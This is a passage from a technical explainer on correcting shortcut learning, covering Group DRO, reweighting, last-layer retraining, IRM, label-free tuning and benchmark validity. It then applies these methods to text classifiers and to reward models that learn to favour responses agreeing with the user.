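where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight for each group. When a group's loss is high, its weight grows exponentially, and its examples then have more influence on the model. Training takes less than 5% longer per epoch than ordinary training, but every training example needs a group.

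If the 1,000 preference pairs are correctly split into agreeing and conflict pairs, Group DRO has the same effect as CVaR with α = 0.05. The best score for agreement is zero, and the model can do better only by learning about accuracy.

This pressure disappears if the network memorises its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings on CelebA, Group DRO and ordinary training both fitted nearly every training image, but both had a worst-group test accuracy of only 41.1%. When a much stronger penalty on large network weights kept them from fitting everything, Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because it left the rare group poorly fitted. Stopping training early worked about as well, with 88.3% for Group DRO.

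Small groups still generalise worse. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but too large a C helped the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

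### Balancing the groups

Reweighting gives every group the same total weight, so each conflict pair in the preference data would count 19 times as much as an agreeing pair. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which would leave 50 pairs of each kind.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that these simple methods matched the best specialised ones, trained faster and added no settings to tune. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, when the data have heavy tails, discarding some of the data can help a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which can pull the boundary towards the shortcut.

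Fixed weights don't adjust to how hard each group is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues compared reweighting with Group DRO on worst-group accuracy. Reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9%. On a text dataset, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training. They prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as minimising the worst-group loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

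Group DRO also tolerates some wrong assignments better. The table shows the score that the best agreement-only reward model would give to agreement after training on several imperfect splits of the 1,000 pairs. Ordinary training gives a score of 2.9, and a score of zero means the model does not use agreement.

| Contents of the smaller inferred group | Group DRO | Reweighting or subsampling |
|---|---|---|
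| All 50 conflict pairs | 0 | 0 |
| 25 of the conflict pairs | 0 | −0.05 |
| 50 conflict pairs and 50 agreeing ones | 0 | 1.1 |
| 50 conflict pairs and 150 agreeing ones | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Missing half the conflict pairs does little harm, although it leaves the model fewer examples to learn accuracy from. Including many agreeing pairs does more damage, because agreement then still predicts most of the weighted labels. A small, pure group is therefore better than a large one that catches every conflict but also includes many agreeing pairs.

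*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group has much noisier labels than the others, Group DRO either overfits the noise or never equalises the losses. In the earlier example, 3% of labels were wrong overall, but about 37% were wrong in the error set of 77 pairs. The error set's loss therefore stays high, and Group DRO keeps giving it weight.

Pezeshki and colleagues report the same ranking with XRM's inferred groups. Averaged over seven datasets, worst-group accuracy was 78.1% with Group DRO, 75.4% with reweighting and 70.8% with subsampling. On one text dataset, subsampling with XRM's groups scored about 21 points lower than simply balancing the classes.

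### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature but give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) uses this idea in Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except its last layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Refitting takes only minutes on one GPU, even for large image models.

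*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this step as fitting a logistic regression to the frozen network's features on a group-balanced subset of the data. A reward model's last layer could be retrained the same way, by fitting a logistic regression to z(preferred) − z(rejected), where z is the model's representation of a response.

DFR needs group labels only for the small dataset, but labeling mistakes there matter, as they do in subsampling. If half the supposed conflict pairs are really agreeing ones, agreement still predicts 75% of the balanced set. DFR also can't recover a feature the network has discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that key attributes sometimes disappear towards the last layer. They selected features from all layers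 instead and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The small dataset should also be new to the network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, refitted the last layer on 32 images from the original training set. The network usually already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed.

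### Invariant risk minimization

IRM uses environments instead of groups. It looks for features Φ and a classifier β such that β is the best possible classifier on those features in every environment. Solving this directly is difficult because the condition contains a separate training problem for each environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore introduced a practical version called IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at w = 1 and minimises

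Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ [d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ)]² },

with the derivative taken at w = 1. Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is the one EIIL uses to find environments. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate its square, which is to multiply the derivatives from two separate random batches. Squaring the derivative from a single batch would count sampling noise as instability.

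Ordinary training produces a reward model that relies only on agreement. For this model, the squared derivatives sum to 7.8 when the two environments are the agreeing pairs and the conflict pairs. If the environments were the two websites where agreement predicts the label 99% and 91% of the time, the sum would be 0.028, so the penalty would need to be nearly 300 times as strong to have the same effect. Splitting the data into two random halves would give almost no penalty.

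A small penalty doesn't prove that the model has learned the intended rule. A model that gives every response the same score has a penalty of zero. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports a case where the penalty was near zero but the predictions were not invariant.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can fail even with unlimited data and correct environments. In their model, some Gaussian features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d others have a relation that changes. If the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the solution relies on the changing features. EIIL and XRM produce two environments, which would therefore be enough for only one changing feature.

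For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. Some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and almost matches the ideal predictor on the training data, but behaves like an ordinary model once the environment changes enough. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, the predictor's accuracy is almost zero. The theorem holds unless the training environments nearly cover the possible test environments. It shows only that such a predictor exists, and a network might not learn it. The researchers also extend these results to several alternatives to IRM.

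Experiments at the time were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that compares training methods under identical conditions. Averaged over seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the eight alternatives. Its average accuracy depended on how the researchers chose the final model. It was 67.0% when they used validation data from the training environments, 63.8% when they held out one training environment at a time, and 68.9% when they used data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have.

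Later work found modest gains. Pezeshki and colleagues ran CORAL, the strongest single-model method in DomainBed, on five DomainBed datasets. Accuracy on the hardest environment averaged 46.7% with ordinary training, 49.3% with CORAL using the recorded environments, and 49.4% with CORAL using the environments XRM found. IRMv1's penalty is still in use. Wang and colleagues included it in ProME in 2026, although refitting the last layer raised their Waterbirds score much more than the penalty did.

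### How tuning brings the group labels back

All these methods have settings, such as when to stop training, how strongly to penalise large weights and how much to upweight the error set. Many methods that train without group labels still choose these settings using a validation set in which people have labelled the groups. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training.

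Pezeshki and colleagues collected results for several methods with and without group labels on the validation set. The first number in each cell is the worst-group accuracy with those labels, and the second is the worst-group accuracy without them. The EIIL averages cover the three datasets that have both results.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average | Datasets in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
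| JTT | 86.7% → 71.2% | 81.1% → 48.3% | 76.2% → 58.9% | All four |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% → 75.0% | 77.2% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 56.9% | All four |
| EIIL | 78.7% → 64.5% | 77.8% → 41.7% | 75.5% → 57.0% | Three |
| Ordinary training | 72.6% → 66.4% | 47.2% → 54.3% | 64.3% → 63.9% | All four |

The four datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Many of the figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little. But without group labels in the validation set, JTT lost 17 points on average and Learning from Failure lost 12, which left both below ordinary training. Their advantage seems to have depended on those labels.

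A validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training set, so choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy can select one that relies on the shortcut. Suppose a developer holds out 200 preference pairs, and in ten of them the more accurate response is not the more agreeable one. A reward model that follows agreement scores 95%, while one that judges accuracy but makes mistakes on 6% of pairs scores 94%. The developer would therefore choose the model that rewards agreement. When JTT was tuned without group labels on CelebA, its average accuracy rose from 88.0% to 95.9%, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 33 points. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also found that models with high validation accuracy often did poorly on test data, and attributes this to the shortcut in the validation set.

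Adding group labels to a validation set by hand solves the tuning problem, but Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of discovering environments. A developer with those labels could use them to refit the last layer and might not need to search for environments.

### Choosing settings without group labels

XRM selects the twins with the most flipped labels, then tunes the final classifier on the groups they infer in the validation set. It averaged 80.4% over the same four datasets, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO with human group labels in both training and validation. Pezeshki and colleagues call JTT the second-best method without group labels, but their table lists another method, BAM, at 79.8%.

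In one comparison, they trained ordinary models, which don't use groups, and varied only the labels used to choose the settings. Worst-group accuracy over seven datasets averaged 58.3% when they tuned with class labels alone, 60.1% with XRM's groups and 60.8% with human-labelled groups. For tuning, the inferred groups therefore gave most of the small benefit of human group labels.

When the groups are also used in training, XRM's groups and human ones give similar results on six of the same seven datasets. Group DRO averaged 79.5% with XRM's groups and 80.1% with human ones. Across all seven, the averages are 78.1% and 70.1%, but XRM's lead comes from the two-colour digits, where the human environments hid the shortcut.

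The flip count relies on the same assumption as XRM, that the easier feature is the shortcut. If the easier feature is the intended one, more flips mean a worse split, and a validation set divided the same way will not reveal the mistake. Garg and colleagues tuned their classification tree on the lowest accuracy among the groups it had formed, so it has a similar weakness.

Delzer and Bender tested a criterion based on a teacher's judgement, the "feedback accuracy" from Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). CFKD makes small changes to an image until the model's classification changes, and a teacher then says whether the true class has changed too. Feedback accuracy is the share of these altered images whose true class has changed, according to the teacher. A model that relies on a shortcut scores low because changing the shortcut alone is enough to change its classification. For preference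 pairs, a developer could edit a response until the reward model reversed its preference, then ask an annotator whether the edit had changed the response's accuracy. This requires no group labels, but the teacher must be able to recognise the intended rule.

### Whether the benchmarks can be trusted

Even with perfect tuning, a method's rank depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods on eight benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. DFR came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++. In the paper's own evaluation, LISA came first on Waterbirds instead.

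They proposed that a useful benchmark should satisfy three conditions:

- Ordinary training does noticeably worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as other benchmarks do when the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

They measured that difficulty by comparing how well a reweighted model and an ordinary model predict the labels of the worst test group. Their statistic K is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, so it is high when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

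ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three conditions. An ordinary model's accuracy barely differed between the dataset's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. MultiNLI, a text dataset, failed the third condition. Waterbirds tied for best on that condition with a version that Bell and colleagues made using urban and rural backgrounds. Reweighting, resampling and Group DRO were among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks.

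Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by finding the benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best on it. This gave the best result on five of eight test datasets, but average worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher, at 71.8% compared with 71.5% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Always using resampling, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks, would have given 72.3%. Calculating K also requires group labels, so this approach is of little use to a developer without them.

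In a study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested how methods perform when conflict examples are extremely scarce. They used nine variants of five image datasets. Eight had 1,000 images each and a shortcut that held for 98% of one or both classes. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth variant was a medical dataset of 1,507 images with a naturally occurring shortcut. All the corrections started from the same biased networks.

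The researchers ran Group DRO and DFR first with true group labels and then with labels from SpRAy, which clusters images by the features the model relied on. SpRAy gave usable labels for five variants, usually after the researchers picked out clusters by hand. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged from their results.

| | Nine variants, true labels | Five variants, true labels | Five variants, inferred labels |
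|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 44.0% | 38.6% |

Without correction, the networks averaged 22.3% on both sets of variants. CFKD, which uses no group labels, averaged 63.4% on the nine variants. However, its teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut, and DFR was at a disadvantage because it had no new images for refitting.

Inferred labels lowered accuracy only slightly overall, but results on individual datasets changed a lot. On tissue images from two hospitals, where SpRAy's labels were only 65% to 71% accurate in two of the groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% with true labels to 40.8% with inferred ones, although only 20% of the labels in one rare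 group were right. This improvement with less accurate labels suggests that chance played a large part in choosing the model.

If a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a developer tries 50 settings and each produces a model that guesses independently on four rare images, there is a 96% chance that at least one model gets all four right. Delzer and Bender saw this problem most clearly in methods with many settings. They tested only small image classifiers with one known shortcut each, so their scores may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic applies to any validation set with so few conflict examples.

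### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines the results of these studies for a developer who has preference pairs but no group labels. None of the studies tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Set aside validation pairs before any training. If about 5% of pairs are conflicts, 1,000 validation pairs will contain about 50, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about six points. With ten conflict pairs, the standard error is about 13 points.
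2. Infer groups in the training and validation sets using models that have not trained on the examples they sort. Choose those models' settings without group labels, for example by XRM's flip count.
3. Read the smaller validation group and a sample of the smaller training group. Correct any wrong labels and look for a property that the remaining pairs share. If most are labelling mistakes or have nothing in common, use ordinary training.
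4. If they do suggest a shortcut, write about 100 new conflict pairs, along with some pairs where the shortcut and the intended rule agree. These are group labels too, but they take far less work than labelling the whole dataset. Keep half for a final test.
5. Compare ordinary training with Group DRO or reweighting, using only a few settings for each. Rank the models by their lowest accuracy on any inferred group or on the handwritten conflict pairs. If the difference is smaller than the standard error, choose the model closest to ordinary training.
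6. Run the final test once on the chosen model and the ordinary one. Keep the ordinary model unless the new one does clearly better on the conflict pairs without losing much on the agreeing ones. A model that has learned to contradict users would pass the first half of this test and fail the second.

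## Results on text classifiers

The experiments so far mostly used images. The closest well-measured evidence for reward models comes from text classifiers, because researchers build both by fine-tuning pretrained language models. Most of these classifiers start from BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a passage into a numerical representation instead of generating text. Researchers add a small output layer and train the network on labelled examples.

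### Negation words and identity terms

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word in the second sentence, because negation words are more common in contradictions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each group in the training set.

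| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Either of the other two labels | 134,006 | 3,513 |

The clearest conflict examples are the 3,513 pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions.

In CivilComments, online comments labelled toxic more often mention one of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. A model that relies on this correlation might flag a harmless comment because its author mentions being Muslim. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

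Researchers use two versions of CivilComments. One keeps the eight identities separate, which gives 16 groups, and the other merges them, which gives four. Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable, because merging can hide a low score on a single identity.

### Small gains, mostly from tuning

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on both text datasets. XRM infers groups from the mistakes two networks make on held-out examples. For CivilComments, they used the version with separate identities. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs and includes their two main image datasets for comparison.

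| Training | Groups used for tuning | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 67.9% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary | Human | 72.0% | 74.0% | 66.4% | 55.1% |
| Group DRO with XRM groups | XRM | 72.1% | 72.2% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO with human groups | Human | 73.4% | 73.8% | 86.5% | 88.3% |

Without human group labels, XRM gained 4.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.0 on CivilComments, compared with 21.7 on Waterbirds and 34.8 on CelebA. Both text gains are larger than the variation between runs. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose each method's settings from a single run of ten candidates, so the reported variation does not include any luck in that choice.

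When the researchers used human groups to choose the settings for ordinary training (second row), it did about as well as XRM on MultiNLI and slightly better on CivilComments. On the image datasets, the same tuning added less than a point. So almost all the benefit of human group labels on text came from tuning, and also using them in the training loss added little or nothing.

XRM's groups were a poor substitute for group labels in tuning. Ordinary training tuned on them reached 69.1% on MultiNLI and only 64.7% on CivilComments, where the standard deviation between runs was 9.8 points. A developer without group labels would have needed both XRM's groups and Group DRO to get the gain.

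On MultiNLI, XRM with Group DRO also lowered average accuracy, from 82.1% with ordinary training to 75.8%. This drop was larger than the gain in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO with human groups averaged 80.6%. On CivilComments, XRM raised average accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0%.

On text too, most other methods did worse than ordinary training when they had no group labels for tuning.

| Method | MultiNLI, tuned with group labels | MultiNLI, without | CivilComments, tuned with group labels | CivilComments, without |
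|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.0% | 67.9% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 70.2% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 42.2% |
| EIIL | 70.0% | 64.7% | 67.0% | – |
| JTT | 72.6% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Learning to Split | – | 72.1% | – | – |
| BAM | – | 70.8% | – | 79.3% |
| XRM | – | 72.1% | – | 72.2% |

BAM scores highest on CivilComments. It gives each training example an adjustable term to absorb shortcuts that the model learns quickly. Its score is 5.5 points above that of Group DRO with human-provided groups, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the method. JTT scores well below ordinary training on CivilComments, even when it is tuned with group labels.

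### When subsampling fails

How a developer uses the groups can matter more than their quality. The table gives worst-group accuracy after subsampling in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Groups balanced | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 69.7% ± 1.4 | 65.4% ± 1.9 |
| Human groups | 52.4% ± 25.8 | 71.1% ± 1.4 |
| XRM groups | 72.0% ± 1.2 | 44.6% ± 4.2 |

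On CivilComments, subsampling with XRM's groups scored 44.6%, far below ordinary training. The groups still had some use, because reweighting and Group DRO both reached 72.2% with them.

XRM's second environment contains every comment that at least one of the two networks got wrong, and after subsampling these comments make up half of each class. If the networks had learned some genuine signs of toxicity as well as the shortcut, those signs would now predict the label much less well, which likely explains part of the collapse. Reweighting creates the same balance but keeps all the data, so the balance alone can't explain the collapse. Subsampling also discards most of the typical comments, which probably contributed.

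Subsampling can also fail when the groups are correct. With human groups on MultiNLI, the scores varied so much that some runs must have failed badly. Holstege and colleagues count 1,521 examples in the smallest of the six groups, so cutting every group to that size leaves 9,126 examples, or about 4% of the training set.

### Why text gains less than images

Poorly fitting XRM groups do not appear to be the main problem, because replacing them with human groups added only 1.3 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments. Even when human groups were used for both training and tuning, they improved on ordinary training by only 5.5 and 6.6 points.

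The human-defined groups may miss some shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI only measures reliance on negation, so a split that exposed a different shortcut could improve the model without raising its score.

The explanation that text datasets have weaker shortcuts has the most support on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, and 76% of those are contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" when a pair contains a negation word, and otherwise gives the more common of the other two labels, would be right on 38% of the training set, compared with 33% for a model that always gives the same answer. On Waterbirds, the background alone predicts 95% of the labels.

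A weak shortcut is also hard to find from a model's mistakes. An ordinary model gets about 18% of MultiNLI's test pairs wrong, and at that rate it would make about 37,000 mistakes on a set the size of the training data. Even if those included all 3,513 of the clearest conflict examples, more than 90% of the mistakes would be on pairs that are hard for other reasons. Giving those pairs more weight could easily lower average accuracy, as happened with XRM.

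Fine-tuning data may often look more like this than like Waterbirds. Suppose users state an opinion in only 70 of 1,000 preference pairs, and the preferred response agrees with them in 53 of those and disagrees in the other 17. Learning to favour agreement could reduce a reward model's loss by only 1.4%, compared with 71% in the earlier example. If the model got 18% of all pairs wrong, at most 17 of its 180 mistakes would be on conflict pairs.

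Negation is a partly valid shortcut because it also changes what a sentence means. "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open" because of the word "not", so a model that ignored negation would lose information it needs, whereas a bird classifier can ignore the background without losing anything essential.

Holstege and colleagues' experiments with whitening support this explanation. They studied linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a network's representations. Such a classifier normally has a penalty on large weights. If λₖ is the variance of the representations along direction k, and vₖ is the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to

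Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

Using a high-variance direction incurs a smaller penalty, so the classifier relies more on these directions. Whitening rescales the representations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. The penalty becomes Σₖ vₖ², which no longer favors high-variance directions. Whitening requires no group labels, but it helps only if the shortcut lies in the high-variance directions.

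On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI, the probe shifted towards lower-variance directions, but the change in worst-group accuracy was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that the model may need it for the task. Whitening lowered the worst-group accuracy of NeuronTune, a method that removes features associated with mistakes, by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

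**Label noise.** Wrong or disputed labels fill the error set and could also limit the accuracy that any method can reach. This is plausible for CivilComments because toxicity is partly a matter of judgement. The accuracy figures can't separate label noise from difficult examples, since both cause mistakes whatever groups the model trains on. Having several people relabel a sample of those mistakes would test for label noise directly.

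**Pretrained features.** Pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference, because the image networks were pretrained too. Whether the network was frozen might matter more. Pezeshki and colleagues froze the pretrained image network when they ran XRM, which limited how much of the intended rule it could learn. They mention no such restriction for BERT. A text model that learns more of the intended rule would make fewer of the mistakes XRM depends on, but this effect is inferred from the setup, not measured.

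The contrast between text and images also depends on the experiment. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which Group DRO with known groups beat ordinary training by 9.2 points on MultiNLI, a text dataset, and by 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 26.4 on CelebA, which are image datasets. The unusually large gain on CelebA accounts for much of the apparent gap between text and images.

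### Class balance, model size and pretraining

Some of the improvement on CivilComments is possible without looking for groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models while balancing only the classes. Showing the model toxic comments more often, or giving them more weight, improved worst-group accuracy at first, but with further training it fell back to about the level reached without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the model overfits the rare group within the smaller class because it repeatedly sees the same few examples.

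Two techniques worked better together. Discarding non-toxic comments until they outnumbered toxic ones three to one, then sampling the two classes equally, raised worst-group accuracy to 77.6% on the four-group version of CivilComments. Choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, gave the same ratio as choosing it by worst-group accuracy. XRM's 72.2% comes from the 16-group version, so these scores don't show which method is better. But a developer should try balancing the classes before searching for hidden groups.

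LaBonte and colleagues also point out a problem for JTT. With the wrong kind of class balancing, accuracy on rare groups can fall as training continues, and stopping early no longer isolates the shortcut.

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of BERT and several sizes of image network, ranging from 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size when the classes were suitably balanced. Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, BERT's worst-group accuracy improved greatly with size, and even the largest BERT never fitted the whole training set.

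*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) also found that larger pretrained models did better on the worst groups of MultiNLI and Waterbirds. Pretraining quality seems to matter too. Holstege and colleagues obtained much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3-base than with the older BERT, but whitening still made little difference. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports that the pretraining dataset had by far the biggest effect on worst-group accuracy, although that finding seems to concern image models.

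A better starting model can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut without any split, which leaves less for a split to fix.

### Newer methods that still use group labels

Park and colleagues' method, SCER, changes how a model represents each group. For every label y and shortcut value d, it computes the average representation μ(y, d). Differences between averages with the same label but different shortcut values give a shortcut direction, Δ_s. Differences between labels with the same shortcut value give an intended direction, Δ_c. SCER then adds two terms to the worst-group loss:

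λ_s cor(β, Δ_s)‖Δ_s‖ − λ_c cor(β, Δ_c)‖Δ_c‖.

β stands for the classifier's weights, cor measures how closely they line up with each direction, and λ_s and λ_c set the strength of the two terms. Training discourages the model from using the shortcut direction and rewards it for using the intended one.

SCER reached 76.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 76.0% for Group DRO. On CivilComments it reached 74.0%, compared with 73.7% for LISA, which trains on blends of examples from different groups. Both leads are about as large as the variation between runs. Scores for the same baseline differ by more than this between papers. Park and colleagues list Group DRO at 76.0% on MultiNLI and 70.6% on CivilComments, while Pezeshki and colleagues report 73.4% and 73.8%.

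All of SCER's text results use known groups. Park and colleagues tested it with inferred groups only on coloured digits, where EIIL's groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6% with SCER and 68.2% with Group DRO, but the standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points. Groups inferred from text are unlikely to match the true ones as often.

ProME, from Wang and colleagues, reached 78.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments using BERT-base. As on Waterbirds, much of the improvement may come from refitting the last layer on validation data with group labels.

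### Beyond BERT

Unlike BERT, current language models generate text, and they are far larger. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. The table shows the models' accuracy on one instruction-following task.

| Training | Spurious data | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
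|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| DPO | 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy under DPO when the share of spurious data rose, although it still scored highest. With supervised fine-tuning on mostly spurious data, it scored lowest, so size did not reliably protect these models. This comparison of training methods doesn't test whether splitting the data would help.

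*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses MultiNLI and CivilComments with more recent language models, but it optimises their prompts without changing their weights. Its MultiNLI groups are genres of text, so it doesn't measure reliance on negation. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) is more relevant because it uses data selection to improve large models on natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. Selecting useful examples can overlap with discovering groups, but it is a different task.

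In these studies, BERT is the largest model on which label-free group discovery has improved worst-group accuracy. Its standard base version has about 110 million parameters, and the largest Llama model in the table is more than 600 times as large.

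## Looking for splits in preference data

Text classifiers had problems with weak shortcuts and with error sets full of merely difficult examples, and reward models probably will too. Preference data add two complications. Each example compares two responses, so there are no meaningful classes, and people often disagree about which response is better.

### Why preference training learns shortcuts

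*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting simple enough to solve by hand. Every response has a list of numerical features φ. Some determine its quality, and others, such as length, are spurious. The model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ. DPO then becomes logistic regression on Δφ, the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Fitting a reward model is a special case of the same problem.

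At the start of training, every pair has the same influence, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature. If preferred responses are longer on average, the weight on length rises immediately. To find where the weights settle, Moya and colleagues assume that score differences stay small, so that a straight line can stand in for the sigmoid. The solution is

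θ* − θ₀ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ,

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. With one intended feature c and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight changes by

(2/β) (μ_s Σ_cc − μ_c Σ_cs) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The first term of the numerator comes from mean spurious bias, which exists when preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The second term comes from leakage, in which correlated features share weight that belongs to only one of them. Moya and colleagues prove that if μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero too, meaning it is zero only if the terms happen to cancel.

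The two terms in the numerator cancel in the example of 1,000 preference pairs. If each feature difference is 1 when the preferred response is the accurate (or agreeing) one and −1 when it is not, then μ_c = 1, μ_s = 0.9, Σ_cs = 0.9 and Σ_cc = Σ_ss = 1, so the numerator is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Agreement gets no weight because accuracy already explains every label. Flipping some labels at random shrinks both terms equally, so the numerator stays at zero.

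The cancellation fails if the model's accuracy feature is noisy. Suppose it points to the wrong response in a random 20% of pairs. Then μ_c falls to 0.6 and Σ_cs to 0.54, and the formula gives agreement five times the weight of accuracy. The score differences are no longer small, so minimising the exact loss is more reliable, and it gives agreement a weight of 2.9 and accuracy 1.4. When the two conflict, the model scores the response that agrees with the user higher, even if its accuracy feature correctly points to the other one.

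More pairs of the same kind would not change these weights, because the model would learn the same weights from unlimited data. Moya and colleagues divide the loss under changed conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift term, which does not. The shift term does harm only if the relation between the shortcut and quality changes after training.

They tested this with a small neural network that received the intended and spurious features scrambled together. When they reversed the shortcut's correlation with quality, the network ranked only about 25% of test pairs correctly. Its accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The noise in the intended features had a scale of 1.0, compared with 0.15 for the strongest shortcut. The shortcut was therefore probably the more precise guide to quality, which would explain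 why training on more pairs did not reduce the network's reliance on it.

For their language model test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 comparisons between hotels described in prose. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. In the training data, irrelevant facts such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with quality.

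| Relation between irrelevant facts and quality in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% |
| None | 74.0% |
| Reversed | 64.2% |

A model that used only the irrelevant facts would have scored close to zero in the last test, so this one had also learned much of the intended rule, which would make it a poor reference model. The training data also contained almost no conflict examples, so there was little hidden split to find. Every run used the same 5,000 comparisons, so the evidence that more data doesn't help comes from the theory and the smaller models.

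### Applying the splitting methods to pairs

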